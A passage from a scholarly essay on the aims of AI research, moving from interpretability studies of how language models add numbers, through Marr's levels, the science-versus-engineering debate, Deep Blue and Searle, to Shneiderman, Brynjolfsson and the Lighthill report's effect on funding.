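They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. The model made mistakes because the relevant rules supported the right answer less strongly, not because there were too few of them. By Marr's definition this is a Type 2 solution, and it is not a very good one, since a pocket calculator solves the same problems without error.

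Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models and found more order. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they concluded that three models represent numbers on a helix, made up of a straight line and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add using a version of the Clock algorithm. They could not isolate the step that does the addition itself, turning the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$.

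In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) got closer to that step in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in a single layer that form groups, each computing the sum for one repeating period. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86. The model uses the same 28 neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the model got questions about months wrong, it had often computed the right sum and then chosen the wrong month.

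These findings conflict less than they seem to. One of the 28 neurons responds when the sum is odd. It is part of a systematic code for the answer, along with neurons whose responses repeat every 5 and every 10, though on its own it looks like a rule of thumb about odd and even numbers. In 2024 the evidence seemed to favour a set of unrelated rules, but two years later some of those rules turned out to be parts of one system. Marr warned of this risk when he said that a clean theory can get lost in a large program.

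But the scheme differs from the method children learn at school, and it fails differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, to add three ten-digit numbers. A child works from right to left and always knows what to carry, but the model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units to 11, which contribute 1.4 and 0.11 to the hundreds. The total is 1.51, so the correct carry is 1. The model seems to hold a continuous and slightly noisy estimate of this total. When the true value is close to a whole number, such as 1.99, a small error can push the estimate across that number and make the digit wrong by one.

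The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition develop the circular structure with some tokenizers but not others. Nikankin and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own results, because their models read each number of up to three digits as a single piece.

Arithmetic in neural networks reveals an ambiguity in Marr's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 problems. He usually wrote as if each problem belonged to one type or the other, but a language model may solve addition, a clear Type 1 problem, in a way that is partly Type 2. Marr said that people doing mental arithmetic are doing something well, but that it isn't arithmetic, and this description fits these models better than either label. The distinction therefore has to apply separately to the task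 and to the system that carries it out. Marr's treatment of texture already assumed this, since Julesz's statistics defined a task well, but human vision performs a different one.

### Objections

Critics have often complained that the levels are not really independent. In the late 1980s Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski argued that facts about the brain rule out many algorithms and can suggest what the brain is computing. Neurons are slow, for instance, so anything a person does in half a second can't involve thousands of steps in a row. Marr had partly conceded this in 1976. He described the levels as "only loosely related", but held that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the computation. The tokenizer result is a clear example. But he insisted that the computation depends mainly on the problem, which is harder to maintain for an evolved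 or trained system, because it may end up solving a slightly different problem that its hardware can handle. Poggio, who had helped to develop the levels, wrote in 2012 that it was time to emphasise the connections between them.

In an afterword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Poggio also wrote that he was tempted to add learning as a new top level, above the computational theory, though he wasn't sure Marr would have agreed. If researchers understood how a system learns from its surroundings, they might be able to build machines that learn to see and think without anyone programming them to. AlphaFold and the language models are good evidence for this. Their makers chose the data, the training method and the general design, but never wrote down a theory of the computation.

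The proposal would preserve much of Marr's goal, because a process that is too messy to explain once it is running might still have a short explanation of how it was learned. However, understanding how a network learned doesn't replace understanding what it does after training. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained their network, but they still had to analyze its internals to discover that it was using trigonometry.

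Another objection is that the most interesting parts of thought may have no Type 1 theory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a strong case for this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He accepted Marr's assumption that perception consists of fairly separate parts. But when people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant, so researchers can't divide the process into parts and study them one at a time. Fodor was therefore pessimistic about explaining it.

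Marr was more hopeful, although he wrote that research on understanding stories was still at the exploratory stage, when nobody can even formulate the right questions. In his example, a fly buzzes irritatingly on a window-pane and John picks up the newspaper. The reader sees at once that John means to kill the fly, but would be much less sure if he had picked up the telephone. So the reader must think of a newspaper as something light and flexible with a large surface, as well as something to read or burn. Marr expected that a fairly respectable theory of how people choose among such descriptions would eventually emerge. No theory has yet won general agreement, but a current language model can easily interpret the example. By Marr's own rule, that makes the model an interesting Type 2 solution, and a clean theory may still be possible.

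Researchers in reasoning and language also objected that his standard favours low-level problems. Nearly all his examples of Type 1 results came from vision, including one about how a housefly steers. Marr replied that low-level problems are probably easier, and that this is "precisely the reason for studying them first", since solving a few would make the deeper questions clearer. That is a good answer for a young science, but in the same article he warned that a theory of early vision need not bear much relation to the theory of more central processes, and that assuming it does is dangerous. If so, researchers would mostly carry over to the hard problems their experience of what a well-posed question looks like, and the field could collect secure results about edges and textures for a very long time without learning how anyone understands a story.

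## The scientific goal and the engineering goal

The *scientific goal* of AI is to explain intelligence, either human intelligence or intelligence in general, while the *engineering goal* is to build systems that do useful work, whether or not they explain anything. Marr's goal was scientific, and a company that wants a machine to do most paid work has an engineering goal. The division is hard to apply in practice because researchers with either goal spend most of their time doing the same thing.

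Harry Barrow (1979), in *Artificial Intelligence: State of the Art*, described two kinds of AI researcher. Some wanted to understand the human intellect, so they developed a theory and then wrote a program to test it, much as a physicist or psychologist would. Others wanted to relieve people of tedious intellectual work. They built a system that did the job acceptably and then tried to understand and extend the principles behind it. Both produce a working program, and it may not be possible to tell from the program alone which kind of researcher wrote it.

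### Two questions in one

The contrast between science and engineering mixes two questions. Does the researcher want to explain something or build something? And is the subject the human mind, or intelligence of any kind, including kinds that no animal has? The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Human minds | Intelligence in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Explain** | General Problem Solver (GPS) | Marr's information-processing problems |
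| **Build** | The Turing test, as a goal | AGI |

Russell and Norvig's grid also has four cells, but it sorts goals by the standard a system must meet, while this table sorts them by what the researcher hopes to end up with.

The witness in Turing's paper gets a sum wrong by 100, the same error a person would make by forgetting to carry 1 into the hundreds column. Someone who wants to explain human arithmetic needs a program that sometimes makes this mistake, and for the same reason people do. Someone who only wants to pass the Turing test also needs mistakes, but can insert them at random. Marr would have wanted to know what addition is and which methods compute it, and wouldn't have cared much about the mistake. Someone building a generally capable machine would treat the mistake as a bug.

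GPS is a mixed case because its makers also wanted generality. It still belongs in the human column, at least in its early years, because they considered it a fault when the program solved a problem differently from the student. Researchers with goals in the other cells would not have considered this a fault.

Turing's own goals are harder to classify as science or engineering than the test named after him. Ginsberg's textbook made passing the test the aim of the field, which meant building something that seems human. But Turing hoped that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, which is much closer to AGI. He also gave a scientific reason for the work in a 1951 BBC talk, saying that trying to make a thinking machine should help people find out how they themselves think.

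Marr could go in the left column because he took most of his evidence from human vision. He could also go in the right column, because his theory of stereo vision depends on facts about matter and space and would apply equally to a robot with two cameras. His separate work on choosing between algorithms for *human* stereo vision belongs in the left column.

Researchers usually measure AGI against human ability. Some people who work on AGI would like a theory of general intelligence, but a company could build AGI without such a theory and without making its machine resemble a person. Because people often have several goals, the table classifies goals much better than it classifies people.

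### Nilsson changes his mind

Nils Nilsson, who worked on robots and automated planning at the research institute SRI, stated the engineering view in *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971). He knew that some colleagues wanted a unified theory, but he thought AI was, or soon would be, "an engineering discipline since its primary goal is to build things".

Nilsson's 1980 textbook, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence*, recognised a larger scientific goal, a theory of intelligence as information processing that could guide designers and also explain the behaviour of people and other animals. Nobody had such a theory yet, so Nilsson limited the book to principles that help engineers. His reason for leaving out the science had changed since 1971, when he left it out because he saw building things as the point of the field.

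Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science, or Slogan?*, Nilsson (1982) compared AI to applied mathematics instead. AI researchers develop languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating what those languages express, and specialists in other subjects can then use them. On this view, AI is mostly about the form of knowledge rather than its content. Nilsson made an exception for common sense about the everyday world, since it belongs to no other specialty. He also wanted to exclude low-level vision and muscle control, which seemed to need a different technology. That would have excluded much of Marr's best work from the field.

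By 1987 Nilsson had apparently returned to his original view. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman reported that Nilsson told a conference at MIT that AI was only engineering.

People should have kept using the comparison with applied mathematics for longer. It accounts for those who invent and study techniques without aiming for either a product or a theory of the mind, and who don't fit well into a simple choice between science and engineering.

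### Schemes with more than two parts

Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had already divided AI research into three categories in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In *performance mode*, a researcher wants a program that does a task well, by any method. In *simulation mode*, the program has to do the task as people do it. In *theory mode*, the researcher looks for general principles. Patrick Hayes, who later co-wrote "Turing Test Considered Harmful", used two categories: applied AI, which builds useful things, and scientific AI, which studies intelligence. He distinguished scientific AI from psychology, so his term covers less than it suggests.

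Rogers Hall and Dennis Kibler reviewed proposals like these in *AI Magazine* in 1985. They wanted to explain why researchers so often talked past one another more than to say which approach was right, and they proposed a typology with five perspectives. Researchers in *empirical AI* and *speculative AI* both study natural intelligence, but the first group tests its models against data and the second relies more on intuition. *Constructive AI* explores possible mechanisms of intelligence by building programs, *formal AI* does so with mathematics, and *performance AI* aims to build systems that do a job well. Hall and Kibler asked authors to state their perspective when they reported results, so that readers would know how to judge the results.

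Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, describes his direct experience of the problem in *What kind of field is AI?* (1990). When he chaired the programme of a major conference, the referees of more than half of the papers disagreed over whether to accept them. Referees who disagreed on one kind of paper would swap sides on another, so the cause wasn't just that some were stricter. He also saw symptoms of the problem in programs that ran on the example in the thesis but, in a phrase from Daniel Bobrow and colleagues, simulated "total aphasia or death" on others. Articles showed it too. One about an expert system for bee diseases might say a great deal about bees, and mention only at the end that the author had built a rule-based system.

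Bundy divided the field into three parts. *Applied AI* uses existing techniques to build products. *Cognitive science* uses them to model human or animal minds. *Basic AI* explores computational techniques that could simulate intelligent behaviour. He compared basic AI to applied mathematics, as Nilsson had, and also to what he called pure engineering, such as a study of how different kinds of reinforced concrete age that isn't meant for a particular bridge. Both comparisons are possible because programs are abstract objects that one can prove things about and also machines that can run a chemical plant.

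He separated the parts by whether what they produce can be true or false. A theory in cognitive science can be true or false of real minds, but a technique such as means-ends analysis cannot be, any more than the internal combustion engine can. Only claims about a technique can be true or false, such as the claim that it always finds a solution if there is one.

Techniques therefore need criteria of their own, and Bundy found some by collecting complaints about existing research and turning them round. People who couldn't agree on what made a paper good could often agree on what was wrong with it. His list has five items:

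1. *Clarity*: a description of the technique that doesn't depend on any particular program.
2. *Power*: a wide range of uses, and efficiency in time and memory.
3. *Parsimony*: the simpler of two techniques deserves more credit, other things being equal.
4. *Completeness*: a finished program, or a notation that can represent everything its designer meant it to.
5. *Correctness*: the program does what it should, and any proofs are sound.

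His advice on method follows from this. Someone who wants a program to invent Chinese recipes will probably begin by trial and error, and the resulting program might match a set of ingredients to the closest recipe on file. Most researchers would stop there and publish. Bundy wanted them to work out exactly how the matching is done, restate it as a general and more robust algorithm, and then find out how fast it is, how it relates to other techniques, and whether it works outside cooking.

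The schemes line up roughly like this:

| Proposal | Build something useful | Explain human or animal minds | Study intelligence or techniques in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | Performance mode | Simulation mode | Theory mode |
| Hayes | Applied AI | Left to psychology | Scientific AI |
| Hall and Kibler | Performance AI | Empirical AI, speculative AI | Constructive AI, formal AI |
| Bundy | Applied AI | Cognitive science | Basic AI |

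The right-hand column doesn't show that Marr and Bundy disagreed about where to start. Marr would have insisted on starting with a problem and finding out what its solution consists of, while Bundy started with techniques and asked what they are good for. Marr's complaint that Newell and Simon were studying a mechanism in search of a problem would also apply to much of basic AI.

Bundy's criteria still work well, although they now give different results for a technique and for the models trained with it, which he had no reason to expect. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is a technique in his sense. A page or two of mathematics describes it, and it has proved useful for text, images and proteins, so it scores very highly on clarity, power and parsimony. A trained model scores highly on power but not on clarity, because nobody can yet fully describe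 how it works in a form much shorter than the billions of numbers it consists of.

### Programs as experiments

Newell and Simon rejected a sharp split between science and engineering. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), called computer science an empirical discipline, like astronomy or geology, in which each new program is an experiment. People build computers and programs as tools for the economy, but basic scientists also build them to discover new phenomena and analyse known ones. Newell and Simon thought the public often confused these purposes and assumed that people wrote programs only to use them or something developed from them.

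Unlike most natural objects, a program has a designer, and anyone with access to it can look inside. Newell and Simon gave the example of a theorem prover whose designer hopes to avoid the explosion in the number of possible steps. If the idea fails, the designer can find the flaw by running the program a few times and inspecting it, then move on to the next attempt. There is no need to build a hundred copies and compare averages. This work also produces useful techniques, so Newell and Simon saw no conflict with engineering in the long run.

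Simon (1993) defended the same view in an invited talk, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* was publishing fewer descriptions of programs and more theorems. He argued that the vast majority of what was known about machine intelligence had come from building programs, examining them, and noticing what many of them had in common. Most of the resulting theory consisted of what he called laws of qualitative structure. One such law is the germ theory of disease, which is vague and has many exceptions but helps doctors decide what sort of cause to look for. Simon did not expect the field to produce anything like Newton's three laws of motion, and he thought too much attention to logic and mathematics would stifle it.

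Norman thought AI researchers had not earned the right to talk this way. On the AIList mailing list in the summer of 1987, he complained that their textbooks contained nothing about how to test a theory, what counts as evidence or how to run an experiment. He said the researchers argued from made-up examples and from programs that mimicked some behaviour. He saw nothing wrong with being an engineer, but thought it was a crime to believe you were doing science when you weren't.

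McCarthy (1987), in *AI and science*, conceded part of this. He thought AI had to be experimental because the general problem it faces has no mathematical formulation. If achieving goals always meant minimising a linear function under linear constraints, AI would be linear programming, a branch of mathematics. But nobody yet knew how to isolate intellectual mechanisms or design experiments worth repeating, so good intentions alone could not fix the problem. He agreed that method in AI was worth studying but urged caution about accepting the results, because he thought behaviourism, a doctrine that came from studies of method, had crippled psychology for half a century.

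Whether a program is a good experiment depends on the hypothesis. Running a theorem prover is an excellent way to test whether a certain rule of thumb keeps a search small, but it doesn't test whether mathematicians use that rule. That requires data about mathematicians. Newell and Simon knew this and collected the data, but many of their colleagues did not. Newell and Simon were right that one program can serve both goals, though it doesn't do so automatically, as Norman argued.

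Their argument also relied on programs that people wrote line by line. Working out how a large neural network operates is a research project. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values can behave differently, so careful researchers often train several copies and compare them statistically. AI has become more like the experimental sciences that Newell and Simon contrasted it with.

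### Chess as a test case

McCarthy wanted researchers to choose problems for their scientific clarity, as geneticists chose fruit flies, and he thought Kronrod might be right that chess was such a problem. In 1987 he complained that the organisations that paid for research preferred practically important problems, which was like making geneticists work with elephants because elephants are useful and fruit flies are not. As a result, he wrote, chess had been left to "sportsmen", who mostly wrote programs rather than papers and competed for time on the largest computers or for money to build special ones.

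Deep Blue fitted that description very well. It had 480 chips designed for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second. When it beat Kasparov in May 1997, by 3½ games to 2½, IBM got a great deal of publicity. Yet IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. It explained that earlier designs which tried to mimic human thinking had not been very good at it, and that Deep Blue relied on computing power with a simpler search and evaluation.

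This was an odd thing for its builders to claim, because search and evaluation of this kind came from AI research. The basic method, minimax, works backwards from positions that the program has scored. Suppose White has two moves. After move A, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 or −5 to White. After move B, they lead to +1 or 0. Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0:

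$$\max\big(\min(3,-5),\ \min(1,0)\big) = \max(-5,\,0) = 0.$$

White should play B. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions the program has to score. If the program has already calculated that B guarantees 0, it can skip the remaining replies to A once it finds the one that loses 5 for White. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) means scoring $35^8$ positions, or 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta needs only about $2 \times 35^4$, or three million. At Deep Blue's speed, this would cut the search from about three hours to 0.015 seconds.

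Bundy's example of a clearly explained technique was minimax, which people explain in terms of a tree of moves without mentioning any program. In his scheme, Deep Blue was applied AI, built with techniques from basic AI, and it contributed almost nothing to cognitive science. IBM's "no" makes sense only if "AI" means imitating human thought, which is one column of the four-cell table. IBM and McCarthy described the machine in similar terms, but IBM was pleased with it and McCarthy was disappointed. His disappointment makes sense only if the purpose was to explain something.

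McCarthy was a little unfair to the people who built chess programs to win, since Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, published a detailed account of the machine in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2002. Researchers have also used chess for every goal in the table. Chase and Simon used it to study human memory. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed how many positions alpha-beta has to examine, and their results apply to any game that alpha-beta can search. In 2020 a group led by Reid McIlroy-Young introduced Maia, a network trained on millions of amateur games to predict the next move of a player of a given strength, including mistakes. It predicts about half the moves correctly, and a learner may well prefer it as an opponent to a program that never errs. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single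 method, by playing against itself. It beat the best existing program at each game, and examined far fewer chess positions per second than Deep Blue.

People can therefore work on the same task with different goals. Kronrod's comparison suited those who wanted to study something, and some of them did so productively, but those who wanted to win had no reason to be guided by it.

### Searle's strong and weak AI

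The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms *weak AI* and *strong AI* for two views about how to explain minds. Neither view is about building useful machines, although many people now take the distinction for a version of the split between science and engineering. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets people state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that programs are therefore "themselves the explanations" of human thought.

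Searle had no objection to weak AI. He argued against claims people made for programs like those of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could work out that he didn't, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it had a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

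Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes strings of symbols out of the room. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another the questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has everything a program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The popular reply was that the whole system, including the rules and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand.

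Searle's argument mainly disputes the claim that the program understands. He said he had not disproved the claim that it explains human understanding, only that nobody had given any reason to believe it. Psychologists can still use programs as models, much as meteorologists use simulated storms, and Newell and Simon's comparison of GPS with a student is still acceptable as weak AI. Searle would reject their further claim that the program and the student are doing the same kind of thinking. His argument doesn't affect an engineer who wants correct answers about hamburgers.

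"Strong" and "weak" have since acquired two more meanings:

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, 1980 | Computers are tools for studying the mind | The right program has a mind, and explains ours |
| Many textbooks | Machines can act intelligently | Such machines really think |
| Much writing on technology | AI for one narrow task | AGI |

The textbook sense turned a view about research into a view about what machines can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this sense when it says that weak AI grants "the fact (or prospect) of intelligent-acting machines". The third sense concerns only the range of tasks a system can do, with no reference to the mind. A follower of Searle could consistently predict strong AI in the third sense, meaning AGI, within three years and hold that no program will ever amount to strong AI in Searle's sense. A system that only recognises faces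 is weak AI in the third sense, but it is weak AI in Searle's sense only if somebody uses it to study how people recognise faces.

### Shneiderman's two goals

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use computers, revised the distinction between the scientific and engineering goals in a 2020 paper and then in a book, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022). The book calls emulating human behaviour "AI science" and developing useful applications "AI engineering". Shneiderman considers both valuable, but he objects that designers carry over ideas from the first goal to the second. They give users a machine that resembles a person when a machine that users can understand, predict and control would serve them better.

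His 2020 paper set out four such mismatches:

| What emulation suggests | What an application may need | An example of the latter |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligent agent | A powerful tool | A digital camera |
| A simulated teammate | A tele-operated device | A surgical robot that a surgeon steers |
| An autonomous system | Supervisory control | A control room with human operators |
| A humanoid robot | An appliance | A dishwasher |

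Shneiderman keeps the old labels of science and engineering but divides the work between them differently. His scientific goal, emulation, includes building AGI, which the older schemes would class as engineering because it is a plan for a machine. He therefore counts both someone who wants to explain human memory and someone who wants to build an artificial office worker as "scientists". In the four-cell table, emulation covers GPS, the Turing test and AGI. His application goal would share a cell with AGI, since a dishwasher's designer isn't interested in human minds either. The table doesn't distinguish a machine that works for people from one that works in place of them, which is the difference Shneiderman cares about.

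He also argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, though engineers had long used a single scale on which more automation meant less control. A piano gives its player a lot of control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives its user no control. A modern camera has plenty of both, because it sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer choose the picture and override any setting.

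Autonomous software agents, in wide use by late 2026, are a hard test for this programme. A programmer describes a change in plain English, and the agent reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again, sometimes for hours, before anyone looks at the result. These systems are agents rather than tools, and people have adopted them very quickly. Tele-operation would be pointless, since a programmer who directed every edit could just as easily type it. The technology also owes its success to emulation, because the models first learned to continue text that people had written. On this evidence, Shneiderman was wrong to expect that lessons from the scientific goal would usually mislead work on the engineering goal.

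His advice on design has done better. The agents that programmers trust with real work tend to display a plan, ask before doing anything risky, list every change and make each one easy to undo. These designs combine the two sides of his third pair by putting an autonomous system under supervisory control. A coding agent would gain nothing from the humanlike persona that GPT-4.5 needed for the Turing test. In the home, appliances are still far more common than humanoid robots, though firms that build the robots reasonably argue that workplaces already suit human bodies.

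High automation is easier to combine with high control when a person can check the results quickly, as a photographer can check a picture at a glance. But if an agent makes 400 changes in an hour and a careful reviewer needs one minute for each, the review takes six hours and forty minutes. The programmer can reject any change, but in practice will approve most of them unread. Automation and control may be separate dimensions of a design, but control requires human attention, and the more work an agent does, the less attention there is for each part of it.

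### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about whole economies in "The Turing Trap", a 2022 essay. He distinguished *automation*, in which machines replace human labour, from *augmentation*, in which machines let people do things they could not do before. People whose work is augmented are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of the gains. When machines become close substitutes for workers, the workers lose that bargaining power, and eventually political power, to whoever controls the machines. This is a trap because people without power have no way to change the outcome.

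Brynjolfsson asked readers to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job of that time, such as herding, weaving and making pots. People would have had all the leisure they wanted, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or anything else that nobody was yet making. He concluded that most of the value of new technology has come from new things rather than from cheaper ways to do old ones. He nevertheless thought the incentives to automate were excessive, because technologists admire machines that match people, managers find it easy to swap a machine into an existing process, and American tax law favours capital over labour.

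The name "Turing Trap" overstates the role of imitation. Combine harvesters replaced huge numbers of farm workers without resembling them, and a coding agent that worked nothing like a person would compete with programmers just as effectively. The effect on wages depends on whether a machine can do the job, so giving up the Turing test as a goal does not avoid the trap. The Daedalus story also assumes that the machines can only do old jobs. A machine that could do research might invent the vaccine too, which would answer the worry about stagnation but make the worry about power worse.

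Early evidence supports Brynjolfsson's distinction but suggests it will be hard to act on. He, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff who received suggested replies from a language model. The staff resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most, which looks like augmentation. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen, relative to that of older workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development. The fall was mainly where people used AI to automate tasks. The same product can augment an experienced programmer, who gets more done by directing several agents, and replace the trainee her employer would once have hired to do that work.

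## How the choice of goal affected funding, evaluation and communities

Researchers have long disagreed about what the goal of AI should be, but it is hard to tell whether the disagreement changed what anyone did. A laboratory can state a new goal in a grant proposal and carry on with the same work. A field can also change direction because a technique starts to work or computers get cheaper, and only afterwards adopt a goal that fits.

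### What MIT told its military funder

From the 1960s to the 1990s, most American money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), part of the Department of Defense. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the early funding as generous and loosely supervised. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

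In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of direct and apparent use to the military. In December 1970 Minsky and Seymour Papert submitted their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. They wrote that their goals were "all bound together by the search for principles of intelligent behavior", but the immediate goals they listed were practical systems for visually controlled machinery, understanding text, and applied mathematics. For example, they hoped for a vision system that could run an assembly line without needing each part in an exact position.

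Minsky and Papert described the laboratory's goals differently in its 1971 progress report, which they reissued in January 1972 as *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. It says the laboratory "is concerned with understanding the principles of Intelligence", and lists natural intelligence as one of its three subjects, alongside artificial intelligence and the theory of computation. They mention advanced automation only in a list, but discuss at length why a five-year-old draws a cube as a cluster of squares. They also hope that their education project will become a centre like Jean Piaget's in Geneva.

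Judging by these documents, the stated goal changed more easily than the research. The proposal promised machines to the military and the progress report discussed minds, but much of the work in them is the same, including robots that handle blocks and programs that understand stories. The documents don't quite show that the researchers talked about minds only among themselves. A proposal and a progress report have different purposes, and ARPA also helped to pay for the work in the progress report, so its staff could read it too. In 1970 Minsky and Papert had already told ARPA that machine vision was mainly useful to them as a testing ground for common sense.

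According to the National Research Council, ARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. McCarthy, by then at Stanford, warned in a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, that any government policy on AI would end in disappointment if it ignored the state of the science.

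### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and had never worked in AI. He finished *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in July 1972, after about two months of reading and correspondence, and the council published it in 1973 with several replies.

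He sorted research by its long-term motive:

| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at specific tasks | Reading handwriting, translation, working out chemical structures | Respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of the cerebellum, visual memory, language | Much the same, with most of the benefit going to psychology |
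| B: the bridge, or "building robots" | Mimic human abilities, to help A and C | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, toy blocks | Failing |

By a robot, Lighthill meant any device or program that mimics human functions without doing useful work, so a chess program counted as one.

He argued that the aims of A and C were both clear but had little to do with each other, because automating a task need not resemble finding out how the brain does it. A research council could therefore fund them separately, A with control engineering and C with biology and psychology. So AI was a single field only if the work in B connected them, and B deserved support only if it contributed something to A or C.

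Lighthill then argued that it did not. Machines that combined a camera and an arm had barely managed simple tasks. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly, largely because of the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Ten steps can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Programs succeeded only when people had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. The best chess programs played like good club amateurs, and Lighthill credited this to the people who had worked out how to score a position.

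SHRDLU, Winograd's toy-blocks program, was hard to place in Lighthill's scheme. Some researchers told him that it had restored their faith in a unified field. He admired it enough to add a postscript, but decided that it contributed mainly to the psychology of language, in category C. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend it to a much wider world. His judgement of SHRDLU was reasonable, but it shows a problem with the scheme, because category B can only contain failures if he moves every successful bridge project into another category.

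Lighthill predicted that over the next 25 years the field would split, as researchers in A and C grew closer to the people who used their results.

The review was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill took his map of the field from Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and became one of his fiercest critics. In the 1960s Michie had drawn a dumbbell with automation at one end and study of the nervous system at the other, joined by a bridge with a question mark.

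### McCarthy's reply

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. He argued that this was, or should be, the field's main scientific activity. Its goal is to explain intelligence in general, whereas Lighthill had recognised only the goal of explaining existing brains and minds.

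McCarthy gave reasons to think there was something to study. People, animals and machines all have to act in a world of physical objects with only partial information about it. How to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Researchers can therefore learn by experiment which methods a problem needs. By running chess programs, they had found that a program's skill depended even more on which lines of play it examined than on how it scored positions. Lighthill, like the first chess programmers, had assumed that the skill lay in the scoring.

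They also disagreed about automatic landing. Lighthill pointed out that regulators had accepted that a British system, built with conventional engineering, would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that this system had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. He said a machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows would need AI.

But he conceded that AI had contributed little to neurophysiology, apart from showing that some proposed mechanisms would not work, and that overall it had been "only moderately successful". He also complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper that merely announces it. One newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments without explaining why the programs had missed moves, even though the programs could be inspected.

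McCarthy and Michie debated Lighthill on television in 1973, at the Royal Institution. McCarthy argued that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. He later recalled that Lighthill, an expert on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence.

McCarthy was right that the classification was missing a category, and this seriously weakens the claim that B had no purpose of its own. But he didn't show the council how to tell whether the study of intelligence in general was making progress. Someone who wants a landing system can count crashes, and a psychologist can compare a model with people, but a funder of general research needs some other measure. By McCarthy's own account, many of the papers would not have helped the council judge progress.

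### What happened to British funding

When Lighthill's report arrived, the council was already anxious about money and the Edinburgh researchers were quarrelling among themselves, so there is no good way to isolate the report's effect. It contained no costed recommendations, but people have often blamed Lighthill for the first "AI winter", a dramatic slowdown in AI research. Work continued at Edinburgh and elsewhere after a reorganisation that, in Lighthill's words, left Michie on "the sidelines".

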